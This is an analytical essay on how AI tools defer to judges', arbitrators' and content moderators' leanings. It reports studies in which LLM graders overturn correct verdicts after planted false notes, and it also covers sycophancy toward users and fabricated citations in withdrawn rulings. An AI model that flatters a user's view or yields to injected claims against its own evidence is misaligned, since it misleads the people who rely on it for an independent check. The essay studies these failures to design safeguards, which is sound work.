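English judges have described their use of AI in some detail but have published hardly any measurements. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026) is a speech by Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, who is responsible for the business and property courts. Rozenberg reports in *Judging AI* that Birss told his audience he gives each finished judgment to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot and asks it to find internal inconsistencies. He does not always agree with its suggestions, but he has clarified some draft judgments because of them.

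"It's not judging the case, but it is helping me," Justice Birss said two weeks later, quoted in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He accepts that clerks and assistants can do the same check, but the software does it in seconds.

This is a sensible use because a contradiction can be found without deciding which side should win. If one paragraph of Judge Brandt's ruling put Pellow's written notice on day nine and another put it on day seven, Copilot could detect the mismatch without assessing waiver. But Li and colleagues found, using Reddit posts, that models criticise a person less when that person is the user, so Copilot might not point out a serious flaw in a judgment that the user has just written.

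Another risk is that a judge accepts wording from Copilot that hides a problem in her reasoning. Suppose Judge Brandt's draft says that the engineer had no authority to give up the supplier's rights, and later that the supplier gave them up by sending him. That inconsistency could mean that the result is wrong, but she might miss it if she accepted a smoother sentence from Copilot.

Lawyers could easily test whether Copilot finds fewer contradictions in a judgment when told that the user wrote it. They could plant contradictions in old judgments, some trivial and some serious enough to invalidate the result, then present each judgment either as the user's own or as a stranger's and compare the share that Copilot finds. Birss's account is encouraging, but it can't show how many inconsistencies Copilot missed.

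English judges' other uses of AI come before the decision or have little to do with it. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* quotes a judge who treated AI summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI. Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system Lord Briggs speech* identifies the case as *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax dispute. His check would catch a false statement more easily than an omission, unless he also read the documents in full. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that judges also use AI to suggest ways of anonymising a judgment they have already written.

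In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced a pilot of AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*. Officials compare them to paralegals and say AI will have no role in judicial decisions. Ministers hope to save thousands of hours of preparation.

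The announcement, as reported, includes no measure of accuracy or deference. Measuring time saved, the obvious choice, would give the ministry little information about the quality of the help. An assistant that summarised the prosecution's case more fully than the defence's could influence a decision without recommending a result.

### What US judges report

Jaitley and colleagues emailed 502 federal judges in December 2025 to survey their use of AI, and 112 replied. Of the 110 who answered the question about tasks, 30% said they used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions" and 1.8%, or two judges, to "make decisions". The share who used it to draft documents for filing in a case was also 1.8%.

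The gap between 30% and 4.5% is odd, since judges usually do legal research to inform a decision. They may have taken "inform decisions" to mean asking the tool which side should win. But a judge's lean can shape a research request just as easily, as with the Pakistani judge who wanted precedents for dismissal. A court that regulated only AI use in "decisions" would miss the most common way for a lean to reach the tool.

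The answers also understate AI use. Fifteen judges who said they did not use AI in their work had earlier reported using at least one AI tool. About 40% of respondents reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but several commented that they were unsure what their staff did. One judge said their spouse used AI tools and passed on the research findings.

Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply, or more cautious judges may not have reported their use. Pakistan's stored chats avoid both problems for the tool they cover. They suggest that asking a chatbot about the outcome of a case is fairly common among judges who have one designed for their work, though Pakistani judges have far heavier caseloads and many had taken a course on using the tool.

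Jaitley and colleagues asked which tools judges used, how often and for what tasks. Those answers cannot show whether a judge had formed a view before she consulted the tool, or whether she told the tool her view. Adding two questions on this to the next survey would take little effort.

### Judge Newsom's queries

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, has published some of his queries to chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an insurer refused to defend a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the parties disputed whether that was "landscaping". Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that the trampoline did not look much like landscaping to him in photographs. He asked ChatGPT whether installing one was landscaping, without mentioning that impression. It said yes, as did Google's chatbot. The court decided the appeal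 on another ground, so the answers did not affect the result.

The answer Newsom got was informative because he kept his own impression out of the question. ChatGPT might have answered differently if he had written that the trampoline did not look like landscaping to him. His wording may still have influenced the answer, because he named only one possibility. Parikh found that whether a question names one option or both can change how often a model says yes.

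In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 answers were worded differently but largely agreed on the meaning. He found the small differences reassuring because people's answers would vary too.

Repeating one neutral question shows how consistent a model is, but not whether it would follow a judge's lean. Newsom's practice is still better than most, because anyone can see what he asked and run a paired test. If Judge Brandt printed her request in the judgment, the supplier's lawyers could run that test before deciding whether to appeal.

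### Withdrawn rulings and tools sold to judges

The publicly known failures of judicial AI in the United States have mostly involved false citations and facts. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out misquoted and misdescribed cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The original order named parties who were not in the case and quoted allegations that nobody had made. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

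These commission errors came to light because a lawyer can check whether a quotation exists. Since nobody can look up whether an AI tool would have advised the judge differently if she had leaned the other way, a count of withdrawn rulings will include many fabrications and hardly any cases of the tool deferring to the judge, whatever the true number of each. Staff had typed the requests in both cases, so a rule that covered only the judge's own use would have prevented neither.

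Several judges in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues trusted legal products more than general chatbots for this reason. Respondents most often used Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). A tool that searches a real database is less likely to invent a case, but it can still return mostly cases that suit the judge's wording.

Some companies now design tools specifically for judges. The start-up Learned Hand, for example, sells courts software for legal research and drafting. A tool like this could be better than a general chatbot at testing a judge's view, because its builder controls the system prompt and could make it set out both sides every time. It could also be worse, because the judge is the customer and a company that wants her to renew has an incentive to please her. Laperruque fears the same incentive in software for police and prosecutors.

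Learned Hand, Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw) and the courts do not appear to have published any test of whether an AI tool's answers change with the judge's lean, though some may have run such tests privately. One federal judge let law clerks try Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, decided with them that the risks outweighed the benefits, and formally banned AI for case research and decisions. Other chambers choosing a tool would learn more from that trial if they knew what the clerks found.

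## Arbitration, where the parties choose the decision-maker

Pellow's contract could have sent disputes to arbitration instead of court. In arbitration, the parties agree to have one or more private individuals decide their dispute. Courts enforce the decision, called an award, much as they would a judgment. The parties usually choose the arbitrators and pay their fees. In larger cases, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides and may write the first draft of the award. The arbitrators deliberate in private.

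Each party looks for an arbitrator who will be receptive to its case. Arbitrators must still be impartial, but some will start with a lean, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if an AI tool repeats it. An arbitrator's chats may exist only in her own account, whereas Pakistan's court platform stores its judges' chats. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) cites a lawyer who says that confidentiality makes it unclear how many arbitrators use AI.

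A distorted award is also hard to correct. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but it generally can't examine her reasoning. The supplier could appeal if Judge Brandt wrongly assumed that the engineer had authority to waive the notice clause, but if an arbitrator made the same mistake, the award would probably stand.

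Arbitration has some protections that courts lack. The parties can agree in advance which AI tools the arbitrator may use, and on a panel of three, an arbitrator's two colleagues can challenge a weak argument before anyone signs the award.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of arbitration services, launched the AI Arbitrator in late 2025. It began with construction disputes that had two parties and needed no witnesses. The AAA built it with McKinsey's AI division and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026).

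Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties must agree to let AI software make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The software also selects the arbitrator from the association's list, so the parties don't choose the decision-maker, although they can object to the arbitrator on grounds such as bias. The table follows the process described on the web page for the association's *AI Arbitrator*.

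| What the software produces | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who confirm or correct them |
| A summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues | Both parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| A summary of each key issue | The arbitrator, who can edit it |
| An analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator, who gives feedback |
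| A draft award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs | The arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part |

The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. The arbitrator sees the draft after she has worked through the software's account of the case, its choice of issues and its analysis of each one. She must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After issuing it, she can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

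This order makes automation bias a greater risk than sycophancy, because the software analyses the case before the arbitrator has told it her lean. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a wrong rating first made worse initial judgments than those who hadn't seen it. An arbitrator could avoid this by deciding the case herself before requesting the analysis. According to the law firm Dechert, she reads the case summary and the parties' comments before directing the software to continue, so she could decide then. However, the rules don't require her to record a view at that point.

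The flat fee also favours accepting the draft. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay, so the arbitrator presumably earns nothing extra for a complete rewrite. The software was also trained on awards by AAA construction arbitrators. If those arbitrators tend to misread a certain kind of clause, she may do the same and not notice the mistake in the draft.

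Her lean can still enter later. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 mention an option to edit and regenerate on the screen where arbitrators analyse key issues. If she changed the analysis to favour Pellow, the software could then write reasons for her result, much as Shenzhen's does. The same update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the platform's AI assistant to help the AAA improve the assistant's answers. OpenAI thinks a reward signal based on such clicks likely made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The AAA doesn't say that it trains a model on the clicks, but if it does train one, it should check whether users are rewarding answers that agree with them.

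The AAA requires arbitrators to give feedback on the key issues, which could make them stop and think. But until the July update, a fault let them move on to the amount of the award without giving that feedback.

### No published revision rate

The AI Arbitrator had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Later that year, the AAA extended it to documents-only commercial cases. The AAA has not published how many cases the tool has handled or how often human arbitrators change its drafts.

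The AAA advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. In February 2026, Akin attributed almost the same figures to tests, so they probably don't come from completed cases. The speed figure also fits poorly with the AAA's projection that a typical case will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%.

The missing revision rate matters more for judging how well the human check works. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human reviewer confirmed or overturned the software's decision in each case. The AAA should be able to work out the rate, because AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation by the chief technology officer of the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, lists human edits as one way it monitors accuracy. A useful figure would separate changes to the result or the sum awarded from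 changes to the wording.

Even that figure would be ambiguous, since a reviewer may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because she didn't check it. The AAA also tested the software on completed cases before launch, and it could use such cases to measure deference by giving the files to arbitrators who had not worked on them and showing the draft award to only half of them. Suppose the arbitrators without the draft reached a different result from the software in 25% of cases, and those with it in 10%. The draft would then have removed 60% of the disagreements, compared with about 19% for the risk score in Dane County.

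*The AI Arbitrator*, written for the American Arbitration Association by a supporter of the project, acknowledges the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts but favors the view that they will be "extra vigilant". That may well be true of the first few arbitrators, who know their profession is watching, but it is less likely to be true of one reviewing her hundredth draft.

### A private conversation with a chatbot

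An arbitrator might instead read Pellow's papers, decide that he should win, and ask a general chatbot to help explain why the supplier waived the clause. Her request reveals her lean before the tool has analysed anything, so sycophancy becomes the main risk. The parties haven't agreed to her using the chatbot, may never learn of it, and have had no chance to correct its summary of their case.

Some arbitrators already use AI when writing their awards. In *Artificial Intelligence in ADR*, published by the arbitration provider JAMS, an arbitrator recalls a colleague saying that Westlaw's AI features had streamlined his award writing. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), the American Arbitration Association's report on a study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, says that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Regular users may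 have learned that the tools are good, or people who trusted AI from the start may use it more. Some users may also trust a tool because it agrees with them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

A dispute between John LaPaglia and Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, showed how hard it is to prove private use of AI. LaPaglia had brought antitrust and warranty claims, and in January 2025 an AAA arbitrator awarded him nothing. He asked a federal court in California to set the award aside (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*).

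LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role to Artificial Intelligence". SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* summarises the evidence. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. He had mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past and that he wanted to finish before a trip. The award also contained claims about Roblox and other parts of the games industry that LaPaglia said were not in the record.

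LaPaglia also relied on ChatGPT's assessment that AI had probably written the award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. Chatbots are unreliable at identifying who wrote a text. If the question revealed LaPaglia's suspicion, ChatGPT's answer may also have just repeated it.

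Mealey's *Arbitrator's Possible AI Use Behind Motion To Vacate Video Game Award* (2025) reports that Valve responded that the federal court had no jurisdiction. The court agreed and dismissed the petition in December 2025, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the $75,000 required for the court to hear it on other grounds. The court did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have been improper.

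Even if LaPaglia had proved that ChatGPT wrote the award, he would not have shown who chose the result. The arbitrator might have asked ChatGPT to decide the case, or he might have decided for Valve himself and asked ChatGPT only for reasons. The award could contain invented facts either way. The arbitrator's prompts would be the best evidence of which happened.

### The Quebec ruling

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because of AI-generated reasoning, apparently the first court to do so. In the case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, arbitrators may use AI to assist with a decision but must not let it drive the decision.

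US courts might be more forgiving. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award there.

The Quebec test targets arbitrators who hand their decisions over to AI. It is much less useful against sycophancy, because an arbitrator whose tool always agrees with her is still making the decision herself. The tool may also cite only real cases but leave out those that favour the side she leans against. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented citations. Detecting a tool's deference to the arbitrator would be harder still, since the reasoning may match what she believes.

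### Three arbitrators with three supportive tools

Suppose a panel hears Pellow's claim. His appointee leans towards waiver, the supplier's appointee leans against it, and the presiding arbitrator is undecided. Both appointees privately tell the same AI tool which way they lean and ask for its view. The effect on their disagreement is inferred here, not taken from an experiment.

In the invented figures used earlier for Pellow's file, the tool favoured Pellow 80% of the time when the user leaned towards him, and the supplier 70% of the time when the user leaned towards the supplier. If its answers to the two appointees are otherwise independent, it would support both of them 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). A tool that ignored their leans and favoured Pellow in 60% of its answers would still support both 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), because its answers vary. The appointees should therefore be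 suspicious if they learn that the tool agreed with both of them, but this wouldn't prove that it had followed their leans.

If the two appointees don't compare answers, their disagreement will probably harden. In the earlier example of close points, an independent tool's agreement raised the chance that a lean was right from 60% to about 78%. Each appointee may now feel that sure, but they favour opposite results, so they can't both be 78% likely to be right. Each also brings to the discussion a memo full of arguments for the result she favours and perhaps few for the other. They may be less willing to compromise on damages, such as a figure between £20,000 and £40,000.

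The vote on waiver may not change, however, because the two appointees might have disagreed to the end anyway, leaving the presiding arbitrator to decide the result. The damage would be greatest if she also had a lean and her tool repeated it, because she would be less open to her colleagues' arguments. If she stayed undecided and asked the tool a neutral question, she could still get a useful second opinion. The panel could also compare what each member asked and what the tool answered, which a judge sitting alone can't do.

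### Disclosure and delegation

Arbitral bodies have responded to AI mainly with rules about who decides and what the parties must be told. Organisations in Britain, Sweden, Austria and the United States have issued guidance, according to Akin. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and tell the parties which tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines forbid arbitrators to delegate their decision-making to AI but don't generally require disclosure. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline also calls for arbitrators to keep control of the decision, and encourages them to consult the parties about using AI. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

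No arbitral body appears to have a specific rule about tools that agree too readily with their users. Akin mentions in passing that some AI tools "may be designed to please their users". Pellow's appointee could tell the parties that she used AI, check every citation and make the decision herself, and still rely on a tool that repeated her lean.

The parties would learn more if she disclosed the wording of her requests, since they could then run a paired test. But a request that begins "I am minded to find for Pellow" would reveal her view before the panel had finished deliberating. Disclosing the wording with the award would avoid this, though it might still breach the confidentiality of the deliberations. The supplier would also have few grounds for challenging the award, even if the test showed that the tool had followed her lean.

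## Content-moderation appeals and the pull of the first decision

An arbitrator may bring her own lean to a case, but an appeal reviewer at a social media platform usually gets one from the platform's earlier decision to remove the post or leave it up. That decision can sway the reviewer, any AI tool she consults, or a model that handles the appeal without her.

### From flag to outside review

Suppose Pellow posts a photo of his spoiled fish on Facebook with the caption "Whoever serviced this cold room should be gutted." Software flags the caption as a possible threat. It may remove the post or send it to a human reviewer, who makes the first decision. Pellow then gets a notice that he broke the rules on violence, and his account may receive a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards later penalties. He appeals, and the platform reviews the post again.

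If the platform stands by the removal, he can appeal to an outside body. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions independently. *Users Can Now Appeal Content Left Up on Facebook or Instagram* (Rosen, 2021) reports that users could at first ask the Board to restore a post once the company had reviewed it again and upheld the removal. In April 2021, they gained the right to challenge other people's posts that the company had left up. The Board selects only a few cases, and its decisions on them bind Meta.

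Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to a certified independent body under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and charges users nothing. Its staff ask the platform for the post and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts the average wait for a decision at 65 days. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to carry out their decisions.

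Article 20(6) of the Act also requires platforms to decide internal appeals under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule doesn't apply to the first decision, and it doesn't control what the staff see. A reviewer could defer to the software and still arguably satisfy the rule, for example by reading a model's verdict, glancing at Pellow's post and confirming the removal.

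### What reviewers see

Under Meta's *Data Policy for the Oversight Board’s data processing activities* (2026), the company sends the Oversight Board the post's case history, including what the first reviewer did, and the policy reason for the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe must also know what the platform decided, since it has to judge whether that decision followed the rules. Staff at an outside review body could still read the post and form a view before they read the platform's reasons.

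Meta has published less about its internal reviews. In the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the company explained that when users report an account, it considers the profile picture, name, strike history and a few recent posts. A strike history lists earlier verdicts, some of which may be wrong. If software had misread two of Pellow's earlier fish jokes as threats, a reviewer might take the third as part of a pattern. Meta's description covers reported accounts, though, not what a reviewer sees when a user appeals over a single post.

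Even with the label hidden, an appeal against a removal reveals that somebody removed the post. The way a platform sorts its queue can also give reviewers a lean. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a Meta report on using language models to screen out posts that the company is "highly confident" don't break its rules, so that reviewers can concentrate on content more likely to violate them. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it gives a reviewer who knows about the screening a reason to suspect every post she sees.

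### Language models at Meta

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some posts before acting on them. It didn't specify whether it gave those models the first system's verdict. If it did, the second opinion may have partly reflected that verdict.

The company went much further in March 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever a new system has consistently outperformed existing ones in tests. People will still make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. Meta doesn't make the same promise for appeals over individual posts, although in the EU Article 20(6) covers both kinds of appeal.

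Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back its use of outside moderation firms. Later that year, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reported that language models had replaced roughly half of all requests for human review. Meta aimed to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta said its models made 13% fewer errors in tests than people did and caught 10% more violations.

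Those figures support using models for first decisions but provide little information about appeals. Appeals contain many of the posts that the first system got wrong, and a similar model may get them wrong again. In a case about disabled accounts, the Oversight Board considers an appeal ineffective if the platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". Many commenters on the case complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, though the Board acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal.

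The Board isn't opposed to the change. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write that better models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also urge Meta to publish its test results and warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm and humour, which could be a problem for users who joke about violence.

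Human reviewers can also repeat a first mistake. The Oversight Board examined a case in which Meta removed a news post about the Taliban for praising a terrorist organisation, and a second reviewer agreed with the removal on appeal. Meta then placed the post in a queue for possible mistakes, but fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that queue and none reached the post. The case record doesn't show whether the second reviewer deferred to the first or misread the post independently.

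### An evaluator with the evidence in front of it

Two experiments from 2026 tested how models respond to an earlier verdict. Both mainly used models to grade other AI systems' work, so they provide only indirect evidence about appeals over posts.

The first, *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave the grading models tools to check the work. In one task, an AI agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. When the model was shown no earlier verdict, it confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. The researchers then added a false note that a domain expert had verified that the agent failed. The model found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70.

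The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B on five sets of tasks. They ran each case three times without a note and took the majority verdict, then repeated this with a note that contradicted that verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

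Three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, compared the overturned verdicts with the originals to find out what had gone wrong. In 67–75% of the Claude models' cases, the model had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before overriding it. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to change the verdict. Making an appeal system's model gather more evidence might therefore do little to prevent deference. The Claude models changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated longer, though this may be because harder cases take longer.

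The note's source also mattered. In a separate test on Sonnet 4.6, claims from every source had a substantial effect, but a domain expert's had the most and an earlier AI evaluator's the least. If moderation models behave similarly, they would be less likely to depart from a senior reviewer's label than from an automated flag.

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
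|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each finding | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the model's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass to catch unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning did the most to protect correct verdicts, but it also made the model ignore notes that were right. Whether it helps on balance depends on who is usually right when the first decision and the model's own view conflict. If the model is right in a share q of those conflicts, the warning saves 13 points on that share and loses 18 on the rest, so it improves accuracy only when:

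13q > 18(1 − q), or q > 0.58

A platform would need to know q to tell whether the warning was worth adding. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the model would receive, so it may work less well against the more varied hints in a real appeal file.

### Earlier scores and wrong labels

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested a subtler cue that involved no argument or expert. Eight models scored 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision and gave them the attempt number and an earlier score. They picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

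Across 185,271 valid scores, seven of the eight models marked the texts lower when the earlier score and attempt number were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts they passed by 22 and 14 percentage points. Two of the other falls were tiny, and Llama 3.1 8B's average barely changed. Because the two pieces of information appeared together, the earlier score may not explain the whole effect. The study also can't show whether a high earlier score would have raised the marks.

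A further test came much closer to a moderation appeal. The researchers took 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from its approved purpose, or prohibited. An older AI classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 then reviewed those 222, either with or without the classifier's label.

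| GPT-4.1's answer on 222 wrongly labelled messages | Label hidden | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 48 (22%) | 25 (11%) |
| Repeated the wrong label | 146 (66%) | 181 (82%) |
| Chose the other wrong label | 28 (13%) | 16 (7%) |

Showing GPT-4.1 the first model's label, with the revision details, roughly halved the number of corrections. But even when GPT-4.1 couldn't see the labels, it still gave two-thirds of the same wrong ones. The two models probably misclassified many of the same messages, and the people who labelled the messages may have been wrong about some. So even if a platform hid the first decision completely, the second model could still repeat most of its mistakes.

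The researchers also took the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and gave GPT-4.1 a false label for each, presented as the classifier's. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. With a warning to disregard earlier verdicts, its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the false label. The warning worked less well on the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, where GPT-4.1 corrected 30% with the label hidden and 23% with it shown. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised corrections to 37% with the label hidden, but they remained at 23% with it shown.

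The researchers tried both instructions on only one text. Neither reduced the effect of an earlier score, and step-by-step analysis increased it. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt where the workflow allows. A wrong label is easier to leave out than the surrounding facts of a case, which a reviewer may need.

### What a reversal rate can hide

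Platforms and appeal bodies usually publish how often an appeal changes the result. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its staff could review the content in 2,907 of these cases, and they overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those.

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
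| Platform left a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre decided for the user by default. Counting those cases as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but the centre never judged the posts in them.

Users choose which decisions to dispute, and campaign groups submitted many of the posts that platforms had left up, so the 59% figure doesn't show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Three groups that monitor hate speech account for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. The figure for suspended accounts is especially uncertain because Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the disputes where it did may not be typical.

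A low reversal rate can be just as misleading. Suppose two platforms, A and B, each receive 800 appeals against removals and reverse 160 of them, or 20%. On both platforms, reviewers who properly consider a post decide correctly 90% of the time. But on Platform B, reviewers repeat the first decision in 60% of appeals, whatever the post contains.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals among the 800 | 100 | 400 |
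| Wrong removals reversed | 90 | 144 |
| Sound removals reversed | 70 | 16 |
| Wrong removals left in place | 10 | 256 |

Both platforms could publish the 20% figure as evidence that their first decisions are sound, but only Platform A would be right. GPT-4.1's results include a real example of this problem. When the model could see the classifier's labels, it changed only 18% of them, although all of them were wrong.

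A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, since it may mean that first decisions are poor or that the reviewer gives way to anyone who complains. An AI model that reads the user's written reasons could be sycophantic towards the user instead of deferring to the platform.

The Oversight Board's early cases show how hard it has been to get better figures. In one decision, the Board noted that counts of restored posts lack the detail of an internal accuracy audit. Facebook broke down its error rates for human and automated decisions internally but refused to share them. The Board later asked Meta what share of removals under the dangerous organisations policy it restored on appeal or second review, but Meta gave only a partial answer.

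The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, which Meta restored in 2026 after the Board raised the user's appeal. The Board also records that in 2025 Meta removed a comment that Romani people "should not exist" only after the Board had drawn attention to it. Meta could evidently recognise both mistakes when it looked again. But the Board's interest is a strong hint that something is wrong, so these reversals don't show what a reviewer without any hint would have decided.

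### A blind re-review

A platform could find out which kind of appeal system it has by hiding the first decision from some of its reviewers. It would randomly assign half of 2,000 appeals to normal review. For the other half, it would remove the label, the policy cited, the strikes and any mention of the outcome in the user's statement. It would also mix those posts with others that nobody had flagged or appealed, so that reviewers could not infer the first decision from a post's presence in the queue. The reviewers would decide which rule, if any, each post broke.

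On Platform A, both groups would disagree with the first decision about 20% of the time. On Platform B, reviewers would disagree 20% of the time in normal review and 50% in blind review. By the measure used for bail hearings in Dane County, showing reviewers the first decision would have removed 60% of the disagreements on Platform B. With 1,000 appeals in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points.

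If the reviewers use an AI tool, the platform should add a group in which the tool can see the label but the reviewer can't, because a tool that passes on the first decision in its summary would undo the blinding. The platform would also need outside experts to judge a sample of the posts from scratch, because blind reviewers who agree with the first decision may have made the same mistake, as GPT-4.1 and the classifier often did.

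The blind reviewers should see relevant earlier posts, but not what the platform decided about them. "See you at work tomorrow" may be harmless from a colleague and threatening from someone who has spent a month harassing the recipient. In the account ban case, Meta removed a sexual insult against a journalist after its first escalated review, but did not identify two posts by the same user that placed a bullseye over her face until a second review. A reviewer who saw only the insult could not have recognised the danger, however independent their judgment.

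## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A platform can hide its first decision from an appeal reviewer by removing a label from the file. Judge Brandt can similarly keep her view out of the tool's prompt until the tool has answered.

### Deciding separately and then comparing

Suppose the judge reads Pellow's papers and writes down her provisional result and how sure she is, say 65% for waiver. Her clerk, who hasn't seen the note, sends the tool the whole file with a standard request that covers each issue the parties have listed and any other point that might decide the case, as mootness did in Schlegel's chambers. The judge then reads the answer beside her note. Because the tool never receives her lean, its lean-following rate should be zero, provided it has no record of her earlier chats or rulings.

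Controlling who speaks first is an old idea. In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around 200 CE, the junior judges, who sit at the side, give their opinions first in capital cases (Sanhedrin 4:2). The usual explanation is that a junior judge would hesitate to contradict a senior one who had already spoken. In disputes over money, like Pellow's, the most senior judge speaks first.

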